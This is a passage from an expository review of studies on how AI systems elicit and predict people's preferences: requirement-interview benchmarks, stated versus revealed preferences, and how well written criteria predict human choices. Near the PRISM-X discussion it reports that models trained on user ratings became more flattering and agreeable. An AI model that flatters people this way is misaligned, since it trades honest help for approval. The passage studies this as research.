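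*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because it counts only requirements missing from the customer's opening request. It uses 101 website projects, with GPT-5.1 playing the customer. The best of seven models uncovered 32% of the missing requirements. The models did moderately well on content and on how users would interact with the site, but found almost none of the requirements about visual style. Useful questions often came late in the conversation, so a model that keeps the interview short to avoid annoying the user may stop too soon. Prompting models to reason step by step shortened the interviews but didn't reliably uncover more requirements.

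The simulated customer agreed fairly well with real people about when to reveal a requirement (a kappa of 0.73, checked against 33 real interviews), but it could reveal only what the researchers had already written down. A real customer might realize halfway through an answer that they want something new, as the doctor may have done, and the interviewer would get no credit for it in this test. Newer models may do better than these seven, but the poor results on style are a bad sign for Ines, whose most important requirement is that the speech should sound like her.

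Some researchers are trying to improve the questions that models ask. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) argues that unguided models tend to ask generic questions early on, and gives them structured knowledge about how to interview. Other researchers look for wants that are only implied in conversation. The system in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) analysed twelve interviews about cybersecurity work and proposed requirements that nobody had stated. Experts thought that, on average, 75% of these could usefully automate work or save time. That is a good rate for suggestions, but an expert who agrees that a feature would be useful may not want it much, and the figure doesn't measure how many real wants the system missed.

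Breaux and Singhal doubt that AI models can fill such gaps from what they already know, because models learn mostly from written text and people rarely write down their tacit knowledge. This argument is more convincing for gaps about Ines's family, which isn't described in such text, than for gaps about common problems. Many people have complained online about websites that lost their bookings, so a model can guess that a salon owner wouldn't want that.

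### What a written specification still does well

A written list is valuable even if it is incomplete. People can agree on it before the expensive work starts, and it can expose disagreements they would miss in a friendly conversation. The salon owner and her stylists might all say they want "flexible booking" and find out only from the written requirement that they disagree about who may change an appointment.

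Specifications also make testing possible. After the salon's requirement was corrected, a tester who had never worked in a salon could check the software against it after every change. A prototype can reveal the problem with overlapping appointments, but a later version may reintroduce it unless somebody writes the correction down.

Finally, a specification helps establish who is responsible for what. *Req-Space* (2026) describes an international standard under which each requirement has documented links to the need behind it and to the part of the system that implements it. If a feature fails, or a customer asks why it exists, the team can follow those links. A written baseline also shows when a project has grown. In a 2018 Project Management Institute survey cited by *Req-Space*, respondents estimated that 52% of projects completed in the previous year had uncontrolled changes in scope.

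In a commercial contract, a written list of requirements protects both sides. The customer can refuse software that breaks a requirement, and the supplier can refuse to add new features for free. But a supplier who meets every written requirement may be entitled to payment even if the customer is unhappy, and so has less reason to ask about anything the list leaves out.

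## Studies comparing what people say they want from AI with what they choose

Ines might tell a chatbot that she values sincerity above everything else and then pick the funnier draft every time. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for mismatches like this by recording both what people said and what they went on to choose. In all five, statements were an imperfect guide to choices. There are several possible reasons:

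- Ines may be wrong about what drives her choices.
- She may be right, but the researchers may have measured something else under the same name.
- What she wants may change from one request to the next.
- Her choices may be partly random, so that nothing could predict them well.
- She may know what she wants but describe it badly.

A system that learns from a person's choices can work even if she misjudges what she wants or describes it badly, but it will work poorly if her choices are mostly random.

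### Seven priorities and 29,347 ratings

The largest of these studies, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), compared what people said mattered in an AI's answers with how they rated actual answers. It covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from PRISM, the survey whose participants described how an ideal AI should behave. Participants also rated the importance of qualities such as being factual, creative or safe. They then had conversations with AI models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

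The analysis compared each answer only with others that the same person had rated in the same conversation. Suppose Ines rates four answers 80, 60, 40 and 20. If she is a harsh marker or asked a difficult question, that affects all four ratings alike, so the comparison depends on how the answer she rated 80 differs from the one she rated 20.

Most people rated nearly every quality as important, with averages of about 90 out of 100 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how important each quality was to a person relative to the others, by subtracting the person's average from each of their seven ratings and dividing by the standard deviation of those ratings. They could not do this for 33 people who had rated all seven qualities the same.

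In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{rating} = \text{conversation average} + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_k)\,x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is how much of quality $k$ an answer has compared with the other answers in the conversation, $\beta_k$ is how strongly people reward that quality on average, and $S_k$ is how high this person placed it among her priorities. If people reward what they say they value, $\gamma_k$ should be positive. The full model also adjusts for which AI model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

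### What counts as a factual answer

To estimate $\gamma_k$, the researchers had to decide how to measure each quality, and they tried three ways. For "factual and informative", they were:

- a count of numbers and capitalised words per 100 words of the answer
- a weighted mix of 12 features of the text, with weights chosen to predict how factual other participants found an answer
- the average factuality that other participants perceived in the AI model that wrote the answer

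| Measure of the seven qualities | Average $\gamma_k$, in rating points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature for each quality | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Weighted mix of text features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other people's perceptions of the AI model | 0.85 | 0.23 |

People who ranked factuality high among their priorities gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people found factual, although the first measure alone would make it seem that people had no idea what they reward. The match was specific to each quality. When the researchers deliberately paired priorities with the wrong qualities, the average effect was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the right pairs in the same kind of test.

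The text features failed mostly because they were poor measures of what people perceive. Answers full of numbers and names seemed barely more factual to people than other answers, while longer answers did seem more factual. The number of phrases about risk and professional advice had almost no relation to how safe an answer seemed. A rubric could go wrong in the same way. If Ines asks for factual answers and an AI model turns this into "includes specific figures", the checklist may not capture what she wants, even though she described her priority correctly.

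Poor measurement probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The third measure averages many people's opinions, which removes a lot of noise, while the text measures had to describe each answer separately. The gap between the mixed text measure and either of the others could also be due to chance. Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so the result is about answers that people found factual.

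The effects are also small. An effect of 0.85 points compares with a gap of 52 points between a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation. The models that people found most factual also tended to be those they found most helpful and best written, with an average correlation of 0.92 between the seven qualities. Even people with quite different priorities would therefore often prefer the same model.

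### Requests about length

Length, which the survey didn't cover, had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the other features. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and phrases such as "as an AI language model" took away 2.1.

The relative importance participants gave to the seven priorities did not detectably predict how much each person rewarded length, but their written comments did. Participants could comment after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. The estimated reward falls from about 5.6 points to 4.3 for someone who asked in one conversation out of five, and to slightly below zero for someone who asked every time,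 which would mean that person prefers shorter answers. Few people asked that often, so the last figure is an extrapolation.

These requests may have worked better than the priorities because researchers can measure length exactly. Another possible reason is that people made the requests unprompted, after seeing actual answers, so they probably mentioned length only if it bothered them. The study can't separate these explanations. It does rule out that people were simply describing ratings they had already given, because requests from earlier conversations predicted ratings in later ones.

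Oddly, participants' requests in a conversation showed no clear link with how they had rated length in that same conversation. The ratings covered only the first round of answers, though, and participants may have lost patience with long replies later.

Participants also rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. These ratings closely matched their impressions of the answer but were only weakly related to its measured features. Someone who said she chose an answer for its factuality usually also said that it was factual. Participants may have been honestly reporting their impressions, even if length helped to create them. They may also have made up their reasons afterwards, as in the choice blindness experiments, since they gave their reasons and impressions together after the conversation.

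### Urgent emails and difficult ones

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case that people misjudge their own preferences. Fifty people who handle email at work compared pairs of imaginary situations from a project manager's inbox. In each pair, they picked the email they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 situations covered every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, whether the reply would take much effort, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine.

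Afterwards, participants ranked the four features by how much each had influenced them. Urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. In the 750 actual choices, effort was the only feature that clearly mattered. Its correlation with how strongly people preferred a situation was 0.60, while urgency's was about zero.

The researchers then compared three sets of weights, each of which works like a small rubric.

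| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The weights people gave when asked did no better here than equal weights, much as Dawes found that equal weights could beat more elaborate ones. But the difference between the first two rows is only about nine choices out of 750. Participants also ranked urgency and effort almost equally, so giving urgency a third more weight than effort exaggerates the difference. Lai and colleagues derived the third set of weights from all 750 choices, which gives it an advantage over weights from a survey.

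A more serious problem is that the weights describe only the group, as in the experiment with the job applicant's file. If urgency made half of the participants want help and the other half avoid it, its average effect would be zero. The choices may show something similar, since people wanted help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent unusual ones, but this interaction was not statistically significant.

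Nobody in the study had a real deadline either. Reading that the boss needs a reply by five o'clock doesn't make anyone hurry, so urgency may matter much more at work than it did in the experiment.

Participants' explanations suggest that memory distorts the reasons people report later. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after a choice, but in 66% of their final reflections. Mentions of effort or complexity rose less, from 15% to 32%. Some of the increase is because each final reflection covered more themes. Lai and colleagues think that stressful deadlines are easy to remember, and that people would rather say they were short of time than admit they wanted to avoid hard work. If so, a chatbot should ask Ines why she rejected a draft right after she rejects it rather than at the end of the month.

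### Choices and instructions in a test with lotteries

People may also know what they want but fail to write it down well. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this with 267 American adults. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they chose for themselves from 13 new pairs.

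The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and counted how many of that person's new choices it predicted. Participants had good reason to write clear instructions because the agent's choices could determine their bonus.

| Information about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two of her choices, from easy pairs | 68% |
| The instructions she wrote | 71% |
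| A description that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

Choices worked slightly better than instructions, and the difference was statistically significant. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if the pairs were difficult or designed to reveal inconsistent attitudes to risk. Easy pairs were less useful because nearly everyone chooses the same lottery. Similarly, a chatbot would learn little by asking Ines to choose between a good speech and a terrible one, and more by showing her two good speeches that differ in tone.

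The most informative result is the 73% for descriptions written by Claude, which predicted choices about as well as the choices themselves, even though they were also only text. A written description could therefore capture what participants wanted, at least as far as the AI agent could detect it. Most participants lacked the skill or patience to write one. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and mentioned things like the "highest" prize or "chance", while Claude wrote much more about expected value.

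In the terms used for Ines, these wants were mostly unstated rather than tacit, so a checklist can capture more of them if the writer is good enough. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, however, it predicted only 71% of choices from descriptions it wrote itself, no better than from the participants' own instructions. It predicted 74% from Claude's descriptions.

Lotteries are an easy case, though, because a few numbers describe each one completely. A standard economic model with one measure of risk aversion per person predicted 75% of the new choices. Nobody has such a model for whether a speech sounds like Ines. The experiment shows that people can leave out a lot that they could have put into words, but it doesn't show that they can put everything they want into words.

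Even with lotteries, some people were harder to describe than others. A person might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but then prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so under standard theory her preference should not change. The instruction "play it safe" fits her first choice but not her second. Among people who showed no such reversals, instructions worked about as well as choices. Each additional reversal, up to four, was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the accuracy of instructions and 2.6 in the accuracy of choices. Exceptions to a rule evidently make a person harder to describe, and they also make an additive checklist harder to write.

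Participants also had to decide whether to give an agent their choices or their instructions. Among those for whom one method worked better, 56% picked it, which could easily be luck. Ellis and Huang rightly conclude that people often don't recognise which method serves them better, but the task was nearly impossible. An average advantage of three percentage points is less than half a question out of 13, so chance must have decided which method came out ahead for many people.

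A real system would often have both a user's choices and her instructions, and these can conflict. When they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. The same user could therefore get different treatment depending on which company's model she uses, without being told that there was a conflict.

### Taste in fiction

Reading is closer to Ines's problem than gambling is. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people answered 34 questions about their reading habits and tastes. Each then read 100 pairs of short passages and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The passages came from old novels, modern fiction, poems, an online writing forum and AI models. People who read the same pairs agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (average kappa of 0.14).

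An AI model trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted the others with 75.8% accuracy, while the best method that started from survey answers reached about 62% for the same readers. Much of this gap may come from how the researchers chose which version of the model to report. They saved ten versions during training and reported the one that did best on the test. Each test had only ten pairs. If they picked the best version separately for each test, the best of ten versions that guessed independently at random would average about 74%. Versions of one model resemble each other, so the inflation is probably smaller, but it could still be considerable.

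A simpler model of each person's choices, which involved no such selection, was right about 62% of the time, no better than the survey-based method. However, the survey-based method also learned from other readers' choices and had some help from the test results. *LiteraryTaste* is therefore weak evidence that choices reveal much more than a survey does.

One AI model wrote a profile of a reader from 90 of her choices, and another used the profile to predict her remaining choices with 61% accuracy. An AI model given only her survey answers did equally well. Unlike in the lottery experiment, the profile was much less accurate than the best model trained directly on choices, but that comparison depends on the same doubtful 75.8%.

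Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey questions may have left out what mattered, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how answers relate to choices, or that people's answers may contradict their choices. The first explanation is easy to believe. The survey asked about things like favourite genres, reasons for reading, and the importance of a gripping plot and rich characters, but the passages were only 150 words long, which leaves little room for a plot. A reader could love intricate plots and still choose passages for their imagery. Her answers might have matched her choices better if researchers had asked about sentence length and dialogue instead.

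### Changing wants and random choices

A person's priorities can also vary with the request. In PRISM, people rewarded length more when they had written a long message or raised a controversial subject. On controversial subjects, they also cared less about whether the answer stuck closely to the wording of their message, and objected less to refusals and disclaimers. A single rating of how much someone likes long answers can't describe a person who wants three lines about a recipe and a full page about abortion. Writing a new rubric for each request helps only if its author knows how the subject changes what people want.

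Chen and colleagues estimated how much the reward for length varies between people and between one person's conversations. The average reward was 0.23 on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings. The standard deviation was 0.17 both between people and between conversations. If people's rewards follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would consistently prefer shorter answers. A standard checklist that rewards detail would regularly misjudge what those people want and occasionally misjudge what everyone else wants.

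Stable individual tastes are hard to detect in this data because the median participant had only six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the person's weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. This doesn't rule out stable tastes, because the correlation was no higher than 0.04 even in simulations where people had real and lasting differences of the estimated size.

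People's choices are also quite noisy. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to compare four AI models. In each trial, a participant talked with all four models, then ranked them and separately rated each conversation. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in only 69% of trials, although participants made both judgments about the same conversations, minutes apart. A method that predicts someone's favourite 70% of the time may therefore be doing very well.

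### How much personal information helps

Researchers can test how useful these statements and histories are by using them to predict new choices. Chen and colleagues started with a pooled model, which learns from everybody's ratings and treats all users alike. It correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers that were not in its training data. They then added different kinds of information about each person.

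| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, matched to perceptions of the AI models | +0.02 |
| Add which AI models the person had rated highly | +0.13 |
| Add the person's requests about length and formatting | +0.13 |
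| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Of the 12 personal additions tested, only the requests improved predictions by a statistically significant amount, before any correction for multiple tests. A gain of 0.13 points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, while the more flexible pooled model gained one in about 90. For these data, a developer with limited time would do better to improve the general model than to collect profiles.

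The average may hide larger gains for some people. The rules detected requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and requests for longer answers from 24%. A check by a human reader suggested that the rules missed around four out of five such requests, particularly indirect ones such as asking for more examples. An AI model that read the comments might get more out of them than the rules did. The PRISM answers were also short, came from 2023 models, and sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. People may agree that such failures are bad but disagree more about today's better answers.

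Personal information looks much more useful in the lottery experiment, where 13 choices raised accuracy from 65% to 74%. But the experiment's new questions closely resembled the old ones, whereas PRISM participants could talk about anything. Personal information probably helps more in narrow tasks that a person repeats. If Ines gave a speech every week, her past choices would help more than they do for a speech she will give once.

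*PRISM-X* tested whether people notice the difference that personal information makes. Kirk and colleagues compared four versions of Llama, a small model from Meta, without telling participants which was which. This is how often participants preferred each version's first answer:

| Version of the model | Chosen first |
|---|---|
| Trained on all participants' ratings, with an adjustment learned from this person's | 31.8% |
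| Trained on all participants' ratings | 28.5% |
| Standard model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of this person | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on everybody's ratings, and the extra benefit of adding a person's own ratings was borderline statistically significant. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, though the agreement is less surprising because both studies rely on the same short histories from 2023. The result also suggests that participants shared many preferences, even though they came from 52 countries.

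Participants were less likely to choose the model when it had a written description of them, and they rated it lower. Some descriptions contained only demographics, while others also included a summary that GPT-4o had written from the person's stated wishes, conversations and ratings. These results are not strong evidence against written profiles, because models with a description gave shorter answers, averaging 262 characters compared with 306 for the standard model, and participants liked longer ones. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the descriptions no longer clearly reduced the chance of being chosen, although ratings remained somewhat lower. Larger models would probably also make better use of a profile, so the descriptions may have captured what people wanted even if this model could not act on them.

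In a separate test, GPT-4o played the part of each participant, using her demographics, stated wishes and values, and the transcripts of her four conversations to rank the models as she would. It identified her favourite in 40% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Her own ratings matched her ranking in 69%. A description therefore helps a model predict an individual's preferences, but this one left out or failed to convey much of what she consistently preferred. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might do better with the same information.

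When shown the wishes they wrote in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that these still described them, although nearly half made edits, mostly small. People may be inclined to approve a statement already in front of them, as they are with a ready-made list. But if participants answered sincerely, a person can hold the same stated preferences for two years without those preferences being a good predictor of which response she will pick.

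### When the choice is the worse guide

Lai and colleagues recommend that AI systems learn from people's behaviour instead of asking them to fill in settings. This assumes that behaviour shows what people want, which *PRISM-X* gives some reason to doubt. Participants gave higher ratings to more specific answers, but also to answers that flattered them or agreed with them too readily, even after adjusting for length. The model versions trained on people's ratings gave longer and more flattering answers.

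The model that a participant talked to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30% to 39% of cases. A system that treats attention as approval would often misjudge what people prefer, since people also write more when they have to correct a wrong answer.

If Ines says she wants honest criticism of her speech and then gives five stars to a chatbot that calls it wonderful, she may have poor insight into what she likes. Or she may know that she enjoys praise and have asked for criticism because the speech needs it. In that case her instruction is a better guide than her rating, and a system that learned only from the rating would leave her with a worse speech for the dinner.

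## How well written criteria predict recorded human choices

The studies above used choices that volunteers made for researchers, often only a handful per person. Editors, conference organisers and website users leave far larger records of which texts they prefer, without being asked. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million such judgements of 2.8 million texts and tested how accurately written criteria could predict them. Most of these judgements are votes, likes and citations that websites report only as totals, and about 16 million are individually recorded decisions.

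The collection, called CreativePreferences, covers coding, maths, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Its 42 tasks include predicting which stories on a Reddit writing forum got many upvotes, which papers a conference accepted, and which answer to a maths question satisfied the person who asked it. Maths and code count as creative here because people decide which answers to accept or which changes to merge, even when a computer can check whether they are correct.

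### Three ways to predict a choice

For each task, the researchers compared three predictors, each meant to have at least as much information as the one before.

1. Programs measure whatever a computer can check, such as how a story is divided into paragraphs or whether code passes its tests.
2. The second predictor adds written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud". An AI grader marks every text on every criterion, and a model learns from the recorded choices how much each mark should count.
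3. The full model is a version of Meta's Llama trained on the texts themselves and on which ones people preferred. Nobody has to tell it what to look for.

The measure of success is the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. For story upvotes, the programs reached 0.609, the criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulated share compares how far the last two improve on guessing:

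$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

The remaining 43% is the articulability gap, the part of predictable preference that the full model captures and the best criteria found do not.

This test favors checklists, because their criteria and weights come from thousands of recorded choices. But no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good one might have included a criterion that the automatic search missed.

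For stories, a weighted sum of the criteria predicted choices with an AUC of 0.658, and methods that allow for interactions between criteria did no better. On two tasks about answers to maths and programming questions, interactions added at most 0.002 to the AUC. Exceptions like "jokes, but not in a formal speech" therefore seem to matter little when predicting the pooled choices of many people, though this may be because different people's exceptions cancel out.

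### Searching for missing criteria

To find criteria, the researchers showed an AI model preferred texts alongside other texts and asked what distinguished the preferred ones. They then showed it the cases that the resulting list got wrong and asked for more criteria. For stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, with the gains shrinking as the list grew.

A longer search might still have found something useful. Spangher and colleagues estimated how much using capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to work out how many species they haven't yet seen. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to new species, many more are probably still out there. Here the criteria are the species. Let $G$ be the AUC gained by searching so far, and $\mu$ the fraction of the last round's proposals that were new. The criteria nobody found should then add at most

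$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

On the task of predicting the most-read articles on the BBC's website, the search had added 0.041, and 61% of the last round's proposals were new. Further searching could therefore add at most 0.041 × 0.61/0.39, or about 0.064. That could raise the criteria's score from 0.778 to 0.842, above the full model's 0.823, so this task provides no good evidence of a gap between the two. For stories, further searching could add at most 0.009.

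The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, which isn't always true. After the first round on the BBC articles, it put the maximum further gain at 0.007, but later rounds added 0.018. It also did badly when the researchers added criteria from other published search methods. These raised the AUC for stories from 0.665 to 0.703, a gain about four times the predicted maximum. Gains exceeded the predicted maximum on 10 of 13 tasks.

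Much of the predictable preference that the original lists missed can be captured by adding criteria. For stories, the larger list captures 70% of predictable preference, compared with 57% for the original. Across the 13 tasks, the average share missed falls from 38% with the original lists to 21% with the larger lists and the estimated contribution of criteria not yet found.

### Clues that have nothing to do with taste

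The full model could also beat the criteria by using clues unrelated to quality, such as a notice that a bot leaves on certain posts. The researchers looked for these in three ways:

- They scrambled the words in each text. If a criterion for suspense still predicts votes on scrambled stories, it must be measuring something like vocabulary or length.
- They checked whether a suspicious criterion still worked among texts of similar length, date or topic.
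- They asked an AI model whether each criterion measured the quality of the work or the circumstances in which it appeared.

The researchers deleted some of these clues from the texts. For others, they either compared only texts that shared the clue or subtracted its estimated effect from the predictions. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of the rest, and the checks detected the added mark.

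For stories, subtracting the effects of 70 such variables lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. The variables included very short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue, which some readers probably enjoy, so the correction may have removed some real taste as well. On 10 of 13 tasks, the corrected full model did no better than the criteria. Spangher and colleagues consider those ten results uninformative because the correction is so strict. That is reasonable, but then these tasks don't give firm evidence of a gap between the full model and the criteria either.

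Timing was a bigger problem, because upvotes depend partly on who happens to see a story. Facts such as when a story was posted and how early it appeared in its thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model's score from the text. Among stories at similar positions in their threads, the gap was about 30% smaller.

Comparing the larger list with the corrected full model gives an articulated share of 86% for stories. That figure is probably too high, because the correction lowers only the full model's score. The true share could plausibly be between 57% and 86%.

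### Differences between fields and judges

Criteria predicted choices much better in some fields than in others. This table uses the original lists and, for the full model, reports the better result from two versions, one of which also took the criteria scores as input.

| What the predictors had to predict | Who decided | Programs | Criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
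| Popular stories | Readers | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Highly cited papers | Other researchers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Papers chosen as conference highlights | Organisers | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Code changes merged into a project | Maintainers | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Popular jokes | Readers | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Programming answers that won a reward | The person offering it | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |
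| News stories placed on a homepage | Editors | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

Spangher and colleagues estimate that criteria capture at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, maths, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. These estimates are the study's best evidence for checklists. For predicting which answers programmers in general will like, a good checklist could do almost as well as a model trained on their choices.

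One of the best predictors was whether a joke misdirects the reader before revealing the point, although the researchers had expected jokes to be among the hardest texts to capture in criteria. This criterion is easy to put into words but hard to check with a program. In maths, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted, with AUCs of 0.55 or less. Criteria such as a "brief, inevitable, clear argument" predicted them better.

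The gap also varied with who was judging. Its median was 0.047 for community votes, 0.044 for gatekeepers who accept or reject each text, and 0.022 for experts who pick a few winners. It tended to be larger when more people judged (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). This fits the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, norms that people learn by belonging to a group and that change too often to write down. Experts who have to defend their choices may also rely more on reasons they can state. However, the number of judges explains only about 15% of the differences between tasks, and experts' choices were the hardest to predict by any method.

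The articulated share counts only what the full model could predict, so a list with a high share may still not capture most of what people want. For paper acceptances at one conference, the criteria had an AUC of 0.668 and the full model 0.777, a share of 61%. A random half of each paper's reviewers predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881. Measured against the reviewers instead of the full model, the criteria's share falls to 44%. The reviewers had an advantage, since their recommendations fed into the decision and the models saw little more than the abstract, but there was clearly more to predict than the full model captured.

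### Picking one text from several

A chatbot that writes several drafts has to choose among texts that answer the same request. Spangher and colleagues tested this kind of choice by having the criteria and the full model each pick one text from a group, such as all the answers to one question. Three of the tasks had more than 500 suitable groups.

| Task | Groups | Random pick is a preferred text | Criteria's pick | Full model's pick |
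|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted maths answers | 992 | 42.4% | 50.1% | 56.8% |
| Upvoted maths answers | 1,140 | 50.0% | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Upvoted stories | 523 | 54.2% | 66.7% | 72.8% |

The criteria predicted choices better than guessing in all three tasks, and the full model did better still, by 4 to 7 percentage points. In the 170 story groups where only one of the two picked a text that readers had preferred, the full model was right 101 times and the criteria 69 times. Training on choices therefore makes predictions more accurate, but the criteria provided most of the improvement over guessing for stories and upvoted maths answers, and about half for accepted answers.

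Results on the smaller tasks are much less certain. The full model's apparent advantage for popular jokes comes from getting one more group right out of ten. For code changes, both methods picked a merged change 91% of the time.

### Stories written by AI models

In a harder test, the researchers examined whether the criteria still work on text written by AI models. They generated up to 18 responses to each prompt, using three models and six styles of instruction, and mixed them with human-written ones. They ranked the whole set once with the criteria and once with the full model, then checked where the top response in each ranking placed in the other.

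The paper's main text reports roughly 0.7 against 0.6, which would mean that the criteria ranked the full model's top choice fairly high, while the full model ranked the criteria's top choice lower. Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law. But the detailed results, which cover 852 sets of stories, jokes and maths answers, give 0.71 and 0.69. The difference is barely statistically significant, and for maths answers it slightly favours the criteria.

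Nobody asked people which of these generated texts they preferred, so either ranking could be wrong. The researchers also did not train a model to score well on the criteria, which they leave to future work. They only picked the best of about 20 texts, which is very mild optimisation compared with thousands of rounds of training. They note that the small difference could come from how coarsely the AI grader marks each criterion.

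The criteria gave higher scores to stories with rising action, a satisfying payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave higher scores to stories with rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. In one set of 22 stories about a necromancer, the criteria's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, and the full model's was a first-person confession with no dialogue. Each method ranked the other's top story around tenth. The qualities the full model scored highly sound closer to what Ines means by "more me", although it was trained on strangers' votes.

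One result suggests that the criteria don't simply reward formulaic AI writing. In the larger set of story prompts, people wrote about a quarter of the texts. A human-written text ranked first 74% of the time under the criteria, compared with 55% under the full model. However, a story isn't better just because a person wrote it.

### What the criteria missed

Two people looked at texts for which the full model had predicted the human choice correctly and the criteria had not. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but found it hard to explain what made a text clear or new. An AI model then wrote extra criteria based on such texts, but adding them made no difference to the predictions for stories.

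Longer descriptions predicted the votes better than the criteria did. The AI grader summarised each story in 60 words without knowing how many votes it had received. A model trained on these summaries and the votes had an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.665 for the original criteria and 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories. The summaries closed about 77% of the gap between the criteria and the full stories. In a smaller test, removing all praise and criticism from the summaries hardly changed the result.

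This suggests much of the gap comes from using a fixed list of questions rather than a limit on what words can express. A summary can mention the one odd detail that makes a story work, such as a forgotten passport, even if nobody thought to ask about it. But the summaries describe the stories, not the readers' taste, so the model still needed tens of thousands of stories with their votes to learn which kinds of summary belong to popular stories.

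What counts as articulable also depends on the grader, because a criterion such as "Micro-tension keeps pages turning" is useful only if the grader can recognise micro-tension. With the same 45 criteria for stories, the AUC ranged from 0.619 with the weakest of five AI graders to 0.660 with the strongest. That would put the articulated share at 41% with the weakest grader and 55% with the strongest. The weakest grader added almost nothing to what programs could measure.

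On one of the maths tasks, different graders often disagreed about individual criteria even though their marks led to similar overall accuracy. A total score can therefore be fairly reliable for a crowd even when the marks on individual criteria are not. If a chatbot shows Ines the marked checklist to explain why it chose a draft, some of the marks she sees may be unreliable.

Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal grader would raise the AUC by only about 0.03 on the tasks they tested. The full model is small too, and for stories it was still improving with more data. Better models could therefore raise both scores in the comparison, and nobody can be sure which would rise more.

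### Shared taste and one person's taste

The study measures preferences that people have in common. Its basic equation puts anything peculiar to one person in the same term as random noise. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this, but it greatly affects what Ines can learn from the articulated share.

Opposite tastes can cancel out, as they may have done for urgency in the email study. If half of all readers liked short stories and half liked long ones, length would not help either the criteria or the full model predict their choices. The articulated share could then be 100% even though the list left out something that mattered to every reader.

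The list behind the 92% is the same for everyone, even though one person decides who gets each programming reward in the table. The result therefore shows that most of what is predictable about a typical person's choice can be written down. It does not establish how much of any one person's taste can be.

The researchers also checked whether the gap came from the full model learning particular people's tastes. On similar rewards for maths answers, the gap was 0.029 for people whose earlier choices were in the training data and 0.032 for people with no choices in that data. Adding the identity of the person who offered each reward to the criteria-based predictor closed only 5% of the gap. Most of what the list missed was therefore common to many people.

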